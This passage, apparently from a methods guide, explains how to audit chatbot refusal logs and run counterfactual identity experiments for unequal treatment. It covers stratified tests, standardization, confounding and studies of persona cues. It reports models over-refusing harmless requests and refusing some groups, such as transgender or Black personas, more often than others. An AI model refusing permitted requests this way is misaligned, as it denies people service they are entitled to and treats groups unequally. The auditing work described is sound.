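For ordinary requests, this is 9,000 × 590 / 16,000, or about 331.9. The system refused 450. The auditor also needs the variance of the count, which measures how far it would vary by chance. With N requests in the stratum, the formula is:

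variance = A's requests × B's requests × refusals × non-refusals / (N² × (N − 1))

| | Refused for B | Expected | Difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 450 | 331.9 | 118.1 | 139.9 |
| Sensitive | 290 | 222.5 | 67.5 | 129.8 |
| Total | 740 | 554.4 | 185.6 | 269.6 |

The statistic is the squared total difference divided by the total variance, 185.6² / 269.6, or about 128. With one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 10⁻²⁹. Squaring removes the direction, but the total difference is positive, so the system refused group B more often than expected from that group's mix of requests.

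In the first example, where the system treated both groups alike but the pooled statistic was 122.6, every difference is zero, so the stratified statistic is also zero. In the Simpson's paradox example, the pooled test pointed to worse treatment of group A, but the stratified statistic, about 55, points to worse treatment of group B.

Auditors usually report the size of the effect as the Mantel–Haenszel common odds ratio. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of non-refusals. For each stratum, the auditor multiplies B's refusals by A's non-refusals and divides by N, then adds the results across strata. The auditor does the same with A's refusals and B's non-refusals, then divides the first sum by the second. Here the ratio is 366.9 / 181.3, or about 2.0, so the odds of refusal were about twice as high for group B as for group A on the same kind of request.

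The test also works with tiny strata if there are many of them. When every stratum is one matched pair of prompts, the formula reduces to McNemar's test. The stratified test, like the pooled test, assumes that requests are independent, so an auditor of real logs should still resample by user.

### Standardized refusal rates

An odds ratio of 2.0 is hard to explain to a non-statistician. Direct standardization gives refusal rates instead. The auditor picks one mix of requests and calculates what each group's refusal rate would have been with that mix. In the combined log, 80% of requests were ordinary and 20% sensitive:

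Group A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Group B: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 29% = 9.8%

The gap is 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 5.0, but it depends on the chosen mix. It would be 4.8 points with group A's own mix (70% ordinary) and 3.6 with group B's (90% ordinary). None of these is the "true" gap. The 3.6-point figure measures how much the difference in treatment raises group B's refusal rate on the questions it asks, so it is probably the most useful for a complaint by group B's members.

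Al Hasan and Biswas used standardization in their audit of open models, because some groups appear more often in toxic prompts than others. For each group, they calculated an adjusted refusal rate:

adjusted rate = refusal rate on harmless prompts × overall share of harmless prompts + refusal rate on toxic prompts × overall share of toxic prompts

The "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap" is a group's observed refusal rate minus its adjusted rate. The reported gaps reach 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, although the paper's table for the ToxiGen benchmark has no figure above 0.88 for Teuken. ToxiGen contains roughly 251,000 prompts about 13 groups, and half of the prompts are toxic. The gaps compare the groups that the prompts discuss, not groups of users.

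The name of this measure is misleading, because it shows only how much a group's own rate changes when its mix of prompts changes, not how that rate compares with another group's. In their main text, Al Hasan and Biswas treat a non-zero gap as a sign that composition has distorted the raw rate. In the caption of their table, they instead interpret a positive gap as over-protection of the group and a negative one as under-protection, which doesn't follow from the formula. In the example above, the measure would be 7.4 − 5.6 = +1.8 points for group A and 7.4 − 9.8 = −2.4 points for group B. Under the caption's interpretation, the model refuses group A too often and group B too rarely, but it actually refuses group B more often for both kinds of request.

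To compare groups, an auditor should use adjusted refusal rates or look at only one type of prompt. Al Hasan and Biswas looked only at harmless ToxiGen prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. Because these prompts were all harmless, different shares of toxic prompts cannot explain the gaps, though other differences among the prompts might.

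### When effects cancel

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test adds up the differences between observed and expected refusals before squaring, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose each group sends 5,000 health questions and 5,000 legal questions. The system refuses 10% of group A's health questions and 6% of group B's, and the rates are reversed for legal questions. Group A then has 100 more refusals than expected for health and 100 fewer for legal, so the statistic is zero. An ordinary chi-squared test on each subject separately gives a statistic of about 54.

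To check for this, the auditor tests whether the odds ratio is the same in every stratum. The Breslow–Day test is the usual choice. With two large strata, there is a simpler version that needs only the logarithm of each odds ratio and its variance, which is the sum of the reciprocals of the table's four counts:

statistic = (difference between the log odds ratios)² / (sum of their variances)

For the health and legal questions, the statistic is about 107, so the auditor should report the two subjects separately. In the earlier example, the odds ratios are 2.58 for ordinary requests and 1.63 for sensitive ones. The statistic there is 12.6, with a p-value of about 0.0004. The common odds ratio of 2.0 therefore averages two different effects, though both are in the same direction.

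Whether the effect differs between ordinary and sensitive requests also depends on the scale. Group B's disadvantage is larger for ordinary requests when measured by odds ratios, but larger for sensitive ones when measured in percentage points (9 points, compared with 3). An auditor who reports where the problem is worse has to state which measure they used.

This kind of reversal can occur in real decisions. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) studied police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians among people unlikely to be carrying a weapon, but the reverse was true among people more likely to be carrying one. Whether one group fared worse overall depends on how the analyst averages across levels of risk.

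With many kinds of request and many groups, some strata will show disparities by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a way to search many subgroups at once. They examined 58 combinations of race, gender and age in data on the COMPAS risk scores, and flagged those with a false positive rate at least 5 points above average, while keeping the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%. To certify that a system performs adequately, they use a stricter guarantee that all the bounds hold at once with high probability, because they argue that wrongly clearing a system usually does more harm than a false alarm.

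### Adjusting for many features

Two kinds of request make two tables, but a request also has a length, a language, a time of day and a place in a conversation. If each of ten features has three values, there are 59,049 strata, most of them empty. Auditors therefore often use logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature separately and combines them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × group + c₁ × feature 1 + c₂ × feature 2 + …

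Here p is the probability of refusal, and "group" is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. For requests with the same features, the odds ratio between the groups is e^b. In the example, with the kind of request as the only feature, this ratio is about 2.0, almost the same as the Mantel–Haenszel figure.

The formula assumes that group has the same effect on the odds whatever the other features are. The auditor can add an interaction, a term that lets the effect of group vary with another feature. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether the model fits better with that term. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* uses this test on features of its prompts for ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two systems whose refusals varied enough to model.

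All these methods replace the pooled test's null hypothesis with conditional independence, meaning that once we know what the user asked, knowing their group tells us nothing more about whether the system will refuse:

P(refused | request, group) = P(refused | request)

This is much closer to what people mean by equal treatment, but it is also much harder to test.

### Why no test works in general

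Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that tests of conditional independence are severely limited when the features vary continuously. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every case where conditional independence holds, it will also detect any real violation at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. That is no better than ignoring the data and declaring a violation at random in one audit out of 20.

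*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. Unless the analyst knows to look at that digit, the two seem strongly related and the third seems irrelevant, although it explains the whole relationship. For any real violation, some hidden detail like this could have produced data that look the same.

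The theorem doesn't apply when there are only a few kinds of request, because the auditor can test each kind separately and combine the results. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this, so it is valid, but it tests whether refusals are independent of group given the auditor's labels rather than given the full text of the requests. Text isn't literally continuous, but almost every message in a log is unique, so the auditor rarely sees two groups send the same one and has to assume that similar requests have similar chances of refusal.

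Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easier to judge. The auditor trains two models on the requests, one to predict refusal and the other to predict the user's group. For each request, the auditor multiplies the two prediction errors. If group makes no further difference to refusal, these products should average about zero. The test is valid if both models improve fast enough as the sample grows, so it depends on the quality of both predictions. He et al. found that errors in such predictions are a main cause of false alarms. They also point out that this test averages over all requests, so it can miss opposite effects, as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test can.

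Live monitoring makes this harder still. Most existing tests that allow repeated checks assume that the analyst knows exactly how one of the variables, such as group, depends on the features. In *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, He and Sutherland (2026) present a test that greatly reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the excess false alarms that occur when the analyst has to estimate that relationship.

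*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes Condor, a method that tests rankings, such as lists of job applicants, for conditional independence. Condor uses the task-relevant features to predict both the ranking and the protected attributes, removes the predictable part of each, and scores the remaining association on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a p-value, the auditor draws new protected attributes for everyone 1,000 times, using a model of how those attributes depend on the features, and counts how often the resulting score is at least as high as the score from the real data.

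Ferrara pairs Condor with an unconditional test. If the ranking is associated with race overall but not after conditioning on the features, the influence of race runs through the features. If both tests find an association, Ferrara concludes that race influences the ranking directly. That conclusion holds only if the ranking depends on nothing except the recorded features and the protected attributes. In one of Ferrara's datasets, the "ranking" is people's recorded income, and the method reports a direct influence of race. Income surely depends on things the dataset leaves out, some of them related to race, so calling the influence direct is too strong.

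A refusal audit has the same problem, because the model responds to the whole text while the auditor adjusts only for a summary of it. An association that remains after this adjustment could come from the user's group or from anything in the text that the summary missed.

### What to adjust for

Leaving out a relevant feature is a familiar mistake that causes what Jung and colleagues call omitted-variable bias. The pooled test is the extreme case because it adjusts for nothing. The opposite mistake, included-variable bias, comes from adjusting for a feature that stands in for group membership or is itself part of the unfairness. Jung and colleagues give the example of the Duke Power Company, which required a high-school diploma for promotion although the diploma had little to do with the work. An analyst who compared only Black and white employees with the same education would have adjusted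 away the effect of the disputed rule.

The New York data show how much the choice can matter. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of white pedestrians, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians.

| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
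| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

The full set of features included "furtive movements". Officers recorded these more often for some races, but they poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for them made the disparity look smaller. Jung and colleagues instead used all the features to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then adjusted for that estimate alone. The disparity grew, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons.

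The right figure depends on the question. In a simulation, Jung and colleagues made the frisk decisions ignore race. The regression with every feature found almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted one found odds of about 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. Both results were correct, because race had no effect on the decisions but the rule behind them burdened some groups more than their risk justified. An auditor usually wants the fuller set of features to test for disparate treatment and the risk estimate to test for disparate impact.

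Even in a test for disparate treatment, adjusting for more features can hide discrimination. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that adjusted for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination, because the lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. Dialect could play the same role in a refusal audit. If a filter treats African American Vernacular English as aggressive, an auditor who adjusts for "aggressive wording" will find no discrimination.

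### Adjusting for a biased score

Risk is harder to measure for refusals than for frisks. Officers who frisk someone learn whether there was a weapon, but an auditor rarely learns whether a chatbot's answer would have done harm. Auditors usually have to rely on a moderation score, an automated estimate of how risky a message is. These scores can be biased. Al Hasan and Biswas note that toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag text that merely mentions an identity group.

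Adjusting for a biased risk score can hide discrimination. Suppose that all 20,000 requests in the first example were equally harmless, but a classifier wrongly gave a high risk score to 10% of group A's requests and 30% of group B's because of how group B writes. If the system then refused 20% of the high-scoring requests and 2% of the others, the table would be the same as before, but adjusting for the score would reduce the gap to zero.

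That zero was good evidence of equal treatment when "sensitive" meant real questions about drug doses, but now the result is zero even though the fault the audit was looking for is present. No test on the counts can distinguish the two cases. The auditor has to check the labels, for example by having people rate a sample of high-scoring requests from each group without seeing the score or any sign of the user's identity.

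Adjusting for a prompt's full text has a similar weakness. To study how refusals affect users, Kireyev adjusted for a moderation score and an embedding (a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's content). That was sensible for that question, but in a comparison between groups, an embedding can also encode the user's dialect or stated identity, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect being tested.

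### Who chooses the adjustments

*FairTest* (2015) describes a tool that searches an application's data for associations between protected attributes and outputs, allowing for explanatory attributes. The developer then decides which of the reported associations are bugs and which are acceptable under the company's policies. The tool is practical for finding faults before release, but it gives outsiders weak evidence because the company decides what counts as an excuse.

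Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that courts in Europe should decide case by case which factors it is reasonable to adjust for. They propose that courts use a standard summary statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It shows a disparity if, among people with the same relevant attributes, a group makes up a larger share of those who lost out than of those who did not.

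They apply it to a public subset of the Berkeley admissions data, covering six departments. Women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted. When the shares within each department are averaged, weighted by number of applicants, women made up 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted. Bickel and colleagues found the same slight reversal.

The same method reveals the hidden gap in the refusal example. Overall, Group B sent half of the refused requests and half of the fulfilled ones. When we calculate its share within each of the two kinds of request and average the results, it accounts for 67.5% of refusals and 49.0% of fulfilled requests.

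Wachter and colleagues prefer such figures to significance tests because even a trivial bias will be statistically significant in a system with millions of users. They also want to avoid a "battle of numbers" between experts. That hope seems optimistic, since experts can also argue over which attributes to adjust for. A company could add attributes until the gap disappeared, and a claimant could remove them to restore it. An auditor can limit this by choosing the main adjustment before seeing the data and by reporting the gap under several defensible adjustments, as Jung and colleagues did.

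### Coarse and inaccurate labels

If an auditor labels requests only as "health", a question about a headache is in the same stratum as one about a lethal dose, and stratifying doesn't adjust for differences in how often the groups ask each question. If all 20,000 requests in the first example had the label "health", the stratified statistic would be about 122.6, the same as the pooled one. A gap that persists after adjustment for broad topics, as in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study of advice, may only mean that the topics were too broad.

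Random errors in the labels do similar damage. Suppose the auditor's classifier mislabels 20% of the requests in the first example, equally often for both groups and both kinds of request. The system still treats the groups alike, but the tables now look like this:

| | Labelled ordinary | Labelled sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 184 of 7,400 refused (2.5%) | 196 of 2,600 refused (7.5%) |
| Group B | 232 of 6,200 refused (3.7%) | 508 of 3,800 refused (13.4%) |

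The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is about 70, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference, but here there is no difference. Random errors in topic labels can leave a false gap after adjustment, whereas random errors in group labels only make a gap look smaller. An auditor who reports an adjusted gap should therefore also report how accurate the topic labels are and recalculate the gap with finer topic labels. If the gap keeps shrinking as the labels improve, much of what remains is probably confounding.

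### Requests that only one group makes

With finer labels, some kinds of request may come from only one group, and those requests have no effect on the stratified test. Suppose 500 requests in a log ask how to prepare for an asylum interview, all from group B, and the system refuses every one. The expected number of refusals for group B is also 500, so the difference between observed and expected refusals is zero, and so is the variance. Direct standardization fails as well, because group A has no refusal rate for this kind of request.

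Logistic regression is more dangerous here because it still produces a result. It uses group A's other requests to estimate how the system would have treated asylum questions from that group, and nothing in the output shows that this estimate is a guess.

Kireyev faced a similar problem and dropped a version of Llama 2 from the main results because it refused 68% of risky prompts, leaving too few answered ones to compare. An auditor comparing two groups can report what share of each group's requests has a counterpart in the other. If only 60% of group B's requests have one, the adjusted gap describes only that 60%. For the rest, the auditor can report the refusal rate and ask people to judge whether the refusals were justified, but cannot conclude from the log that they were unequal treatment.

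### Sensitivity to what nobody recorded

No log records every feature that could affect refusals, so a sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded feature would have to be to explain the gap. The simplest version uses the same formula as for prompt mix, multiplying the difference between the groups in how common the feature is by its effect on the refusal rate.

The standardized gap in the example was 4.2 percentage points. Suppose some unrecorded feature, such as a mention of self-harm, raises the chance of refusal by 20 points. To explain the whole gap, that feature would have to be 21 points more common in group B's requests than in group A's of the same kind. Such a large difference is unlikely if the labels are good. A difference of only 2.5 points would explain a gap of half a point, and that would be easy to believe.

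For matched pairs, analysts often use a method from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. The auditor would pair each request from group A with a similar one from group B, then calculate how much an unrecorded feature would have to shift the odds of which request came from group B before the result stopped being significant. That amount is called Γ. Kireyev reports Γ for the effect of refusals on users and treats values of 3 or more as strong.

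Suppose a log contained 55 pairs in which the system refused only one of the two requests, and the refused request came from group B in 40 of them. The same counts gave a p-value of 0.0007 in the earlier McNemar example. But Γ is only about 1.6 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a fairly modest hidden difference between the paired requests could account for the result, a problem that constructed prompts would avoid.

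It is hard to judge how strong a hidden feature could plausibly be. Jung and colleagues tested their choice on synthetic data for which they knew the true disparities. They hid 20 of the recorded reasons for a stop, then allowed for a hidden feature that tripled the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon. The resulting range of estimates easily included the true disparities. When they allowed for a feature of that strength in the real data, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians at the same risk. An auditor of refusals could do something similar by removing the topic labels from the analysis and measuring how far the gap moves. If removing them moves the gap by one point, an unrecorded feature would have to matter several times as much as topic to explain a gap of four points.

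## Experiments that change only the user's apparent identity

An auditor who can query a system directly can run a counterfactual prompt test, sending the same request several times and changing only the identity cue. If a chatbot regularly answered "Oliver" and refused "Mohammed", the request itself could not explain the difference. Adjusting a log for what users asked, by contrast, depends on having recorded the right things about each request.

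### What the experiment estimates

Social scientists used this design to study people long before chatbots existed. In a well-known study that Eloundou and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own, two economists sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

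For a chatbot, let r(x, A) be the probability that the system refuses request x when the cue points to group A. The experiment estimates:

effect of the cue = average over all requests of [r(x, B) − r(x, A)]

When the auditor sends each request under both cues, the two groups have exactly the same prompt mix, and McNemar's test is the right one. If that takes too many queries, the auditor can toss a coin to choose one cue for each request, so that the mixes differ only by chance. The pooled chi-squared test is then a valid test of whether the cue affects refusals, provided the requests are independent. It is never a valid test of this for an ordinary log.

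The groups in the worked table differed only in their prompt mix. If an auditor resent all 20,000 of their requests under each cue, the system would refuse about 5.6% both times, and the 3.6-point gap in the log would disappear. Direct standardization gives the same result, but it requires a correct topic label for every request, which the experiment doesn't need.

The estimate applies only to the cue and the requests in the experiment. A first name may have no effect on responses to recipe requests but a large effect on responses to questions about immigration law. The estimate also covers only the layers of the product that the auditor's queries pass through. Because it is an average, opposite effects can cancel out, as in the stratified test.

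### Real requests under different names

OpenAI ran the largest published experiment of this kind. ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory feature, which stores facts from earlier chats, or from custom instructions, a user-written profile. At the time of the study, it had a name in about 15% of chats. Eloundou and colleagues collected 1.1 million opening messages that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written in English up to January 2024, and generated new responses as if the users had other names. They used 30 common American names to signal gender and another 320 to signal both gender and race. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini.

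GPT-4o then rated the responses from GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's most widely used model at the time, on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. The largest difference between racial groups on any criterion was 0.15%.

Eloundou and colleagues also looked for harmful stereotypes. One real user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model suggests education projects to Ashley and engineering projects to Anthony, it may be stereotyping them, or its responses may have varied by chance. If each name got each type of project half the time, a quarter of random pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it. They therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones.

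On a random sample of chats, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and the newer models stayed below 1%. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer, except in restaurant recommendations. For example, when asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested Asian fusion to "Quynh" and contemporary American food to "Carole".

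Small details of the set-up changed the results. The difference between Ashley and Anthony disappeared when the user asked for "some" projects instead of "5". Across tasks, stereotype ratings were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions, but the two sets of ratings were closely correlated.

We can learn little about refusals from this experiment. By chance, the models sometimes refused a request under one name and answered it under another, and the judge tended to rate such pairs as harmful. Eloundou and colleagues therefore removed refusals from the main analysis and checked them separately, but they published no refusal rates by group. Their data were sufficient to detect even a small gap. With 100,000 requests under each of two sets of names and a refusal rate of 1%, an ordinary comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about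 0.12 percentage points.

Eloundou and colleagues call name tests "an imperfect measure of first-person bias" because they miss differences in the topic and style of different groups' messages. Suppose a model gives worse answers to messages with spelling mistakes, and one group makes more of them. When the auditor replays each message under two names, both versions contain the same mistakes, so the test detects no difference even though members of that group get worse answers.

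### Experiments that count refusals

Li and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each preceded by a short self-introduction from an invented user. The study is still one of the most detailed on how refusals vary with a user's identity, although GPT-3.5 is now outdated. The table gives the p-values from their tests of whether refusal rates differed within each category of user.

| | Censored information | Left-leaning requests | Right-leaning requests |
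|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Age | below 0.01 | 0.27 | below 0.01 |
| Race | below 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Gender | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

"Censored information" requests were those that OpenAI's terms restricted, such as requests for illegal or dangerous information. GPT-3.5 refused these more often for women than for men, and more often for Asian Americans than for other ethnic groups. It refused political requests more often when users asked for arguments against their own side. It refused right-leaning requests from 76% of liberals and 44% of conservatives, and left-leaning requests from 40% of liberals and 68% of conservatives.

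The results for gender are weaker than they look. Neither significant p-value would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests in the table. The study also represented each group with only five introductions, which ChatGPT wrote in a single message. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues compared two sets of Black personas with each other, and two sets of white personas. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between sets for the same group, but refusals of requests for censored information did. A gap between men and women on censored information could therefore come from the particular introductions rather than from gender.

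The introductions also differed in ways other than the trait being tested. The women's introductions often included phrases such as "as a woman", while the men's never mentioned gender. Asian-American and Hispanic personas always named the country their families had come from, but Black and white personas sometimes gave no family origin.

Some of the demographic effects may have arisen because GPT-3.5 inferred users' politics from their demographics. Its pattern of refusals for young, Black and female personas resembled its pattern for liberals. It also treated fans of football teams with conservative fanbases more like conservatives (a correlation of 0.42), and it refused Los Angeles Chargers fans unusually often for all types of request. If age or race affects refusals only because the model infers a user's politics from it, the user is still refused because of a demographic cue, but a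 developer would need to know about the inference to fix the problem.

GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored information least often when they came from the oldest personas. But it gave minors the fewest stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", because it tended to change the subject gently instead. An auditor who searched only for stock phrases would have concluded that it refused minors least often.

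Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal as Silence*, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. They showed it 630 pictures, each with one face, and asked whether the person was female or male. The prompt stated the user's race and gender in 20 combinations, and a control version stated neither. An earlier version of the study, *Refusal as Silence* (2024), gives these refusal rates:

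| Stated race | Transgender user | Non-binary user |
|---|---|---|
| White | 56.0% | 30.5% |
| Asian | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| Black | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| Hispanic | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 32.1% | 17.9% |

Within each race, the model refused transgender and non-binary personas substantially more often than it refused men or women. The pictures were the same for every persona, so differences in what the groups asked about cannot explain this. The effect of race is less clear. White personas had the highest refusal rate among transgender personas but the third highest among non-binary ones.

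The request was unusual, however. A prompt that mentions being transgender and then requires a choice between "female" and "male" may trigger a rule about gender that a question about train times would not. The prompt also put the words "my response is" before the two options, so the model was partly answering on the user's behalf. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4V refused this task more often after these statements, but weak evidence about how it treated transgender people in general.

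An experiment can easily lose its like-for-like comparison, as happened in a follow-up task. Luo and colleagues next asked GPT-4V which features of each picture had led to its answer. It refused about 32% of the time when the user stated no identity. For transgender personas, it refused an average of 26% of the time for pictures it had called female and 23% for those it had called male, so the gap seemed to reverse. But the follow-up question depended on the model's first answer, and pictures it had refused to classify got a different question, so the groups were no longer asking the same questions about the same pictures.

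In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of identity with the effects of other experimental choices. They asked 16 open-weight models to rate how offensive a text was, rate how polite a text was, and judge whether one sentence followed from another. Each prompt mentioned one of 15 personas, in one of nine wordings. There were too many combinations to test on every text, so they randomly drew ten combinations of persona and wording for each.

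All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The average refusal rate was 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for the logical task. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Newer models generally refused less often. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87.4% of prompts and Llama3.2-3B only 0.1%. But the rate for Google's Gemma models rose from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13.2% for Gemma2-9B, so an auditor cannot assume that over-refusal has been fixed in a newer model.

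Prompts about a Black person had the highest average refusal rate, 14.7%, followed by prompts about a white person at 12.3%. The rate for "a man" was 4.3%, so much of the increase seems to come from mentioning race at all. An auditor who compared "a Black person" only with a prompt that named no race would greatly overstate the difference between Black and white personas.

Wording mattered least of the factors on average, but it had a large effect on some models. Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of offensiveness prompts that did not specify an answer format. Its average over three equally common answer formats was 13.2%, so it must have refused almost none of the prompts that told it to reply only with a label. Qwen1.5-32B shows the same pattern.

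The prompts asked how, for example, a Muslim person would label a text, so these personas were not the users. A model might reasonably decline to speak for all Muslims. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about experimental design than as evidence of unequal service.

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Vohra's study of invented diagnoses is more recent and includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but its largest effect depended on one word in the prompt.

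### When everyone gets an answer

Two groups can have the same refusal rate and still get answers of different quality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024, summarized in Eloundou et al.) put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the description suggested limited English or little education. A refusal audit would not detect this, because a wrong answer counts as a fulfilled request.

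In OpenAI's replay, GPT-4o rated career advice to users with women's names as friendlier in 53.5% of pairs, and found that users with men's names more often got a professional tone and more detail. Eloundou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o was oversensitive to such features, so human readers might not notice the difference.

An experiment can also be designed to rule out refusals. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, told models to reply only with yes, no or a number, and asked them whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether an employer was breaking the law, and what salary to request for a job. GPT-5.2's salary figures differed by an average of $1,239 depending on whether the model, when asked separately, guessed the user was Black or white. The model's guess was not randomly assigned,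 so this association does not prove an effect of race.

### Different cues for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race in four ways:

- a first name in a note from the model's memory;
- an explicit statement in such a note, such as "User is a Black male";
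- an earlier conversation by a real person of that race;
- a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English.

For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's answer without any cue from its answer with the cue. Across all the questions, these changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same type of cue, and about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. Dialect was the most distinctive cue, with a correlation of about 0.49 with the others.

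So the kind of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the group did. The groups may still have received unequal answers, because a correlation ignores any constant difference. If every salary for a Black user were $5,000 lower than for a white user, the correlation could still be 1.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the two groups' average answers separately for each cue, model and task. For both race and gender, at least one pair of cues gave gaps in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. An auditor who used just one cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

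The count of eight out of nine overstates how often two cues clearly contradict each other. A result counted as a reversal if the two estimates fell on opposite sides of equality and their 95% intervals did not overlap, even if one interval included equality. For example, a ratio of 1.001 with an interval from 0.999 to 1.003 would count as the reverse of a clear ratio of 0.95. With samples this large, some of the gaps may also be too small to matter. The evidence still rules out treating a name and a dialect as two measurements of the same thing.

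Part of the explanation is that some cues barely signal race to the model. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of users when the prompt called them Black, but only 9% to 36% from names, 10% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. If a name test finds no gap, the model may treat the groups alike, or it may not have connected the names with race. An auditor can check by asking the model to guess the user's race, although the guess may not reflect the information the model uses when it answers other requests.

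The cues also change other things about the text. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and introduces a topic. Dialect changes the wording of the request, so the two groups no longer send exactly the same one. OLMo2 never guessed from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to dialect prompts differed more from its answers to standard English than the other models' did. It was apparently responding to the wording without identifying the speaker's race, but the effect on the answer is the same for a Black user who writes that way.

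Tonneau and colleagues did not measure refusals, but a stated Black identity and a dialect prompt also had opposite effects in the refusal experiment by Haq and Saldías. An auditor of refusals should use several cues that real users might give and report the result for each, because an average across cues could hide a large effect of one of them.

### Paraphrases and repeated runs

A model's answer can change when someone edits the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it in 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, well within the range of chance. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a reader might have taken the 14.9%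 as evidence of gender bias.

Yang and colleagues argue that every edit is a "compound treatment", because it changes the wording as well as the trait. They therefore compare each identity edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. Their other baselines are an irrelevant sentence added to the prompt and repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

They applied this method to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% level. They also repeated a study of racial disparities in pain treatment. It had five significant effects, and the baseline edits also had a significant effect in four of those cases.

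The method can detect bias. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction when models had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. But none of their tests measured refusals, and their medical tests changed the identity of the patient rather than the user.

Another weakness of comparing 14.9% with 14.1% is that both figures count changes in either direction. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests under two names, A and B, and the outcome differs for 140 of them. The system refused 100 of these only for B and 40 only for A. A paraphrase also changes the outcome for 140 requests, but 70 become refusals and 70 become answers, so the overall refusal rate stays the same. Both edits change 14% of outcomes, so an auditor who compared only those percentages would dismiss a serious gap of 6 percentage points between B's refusal rate and A's.

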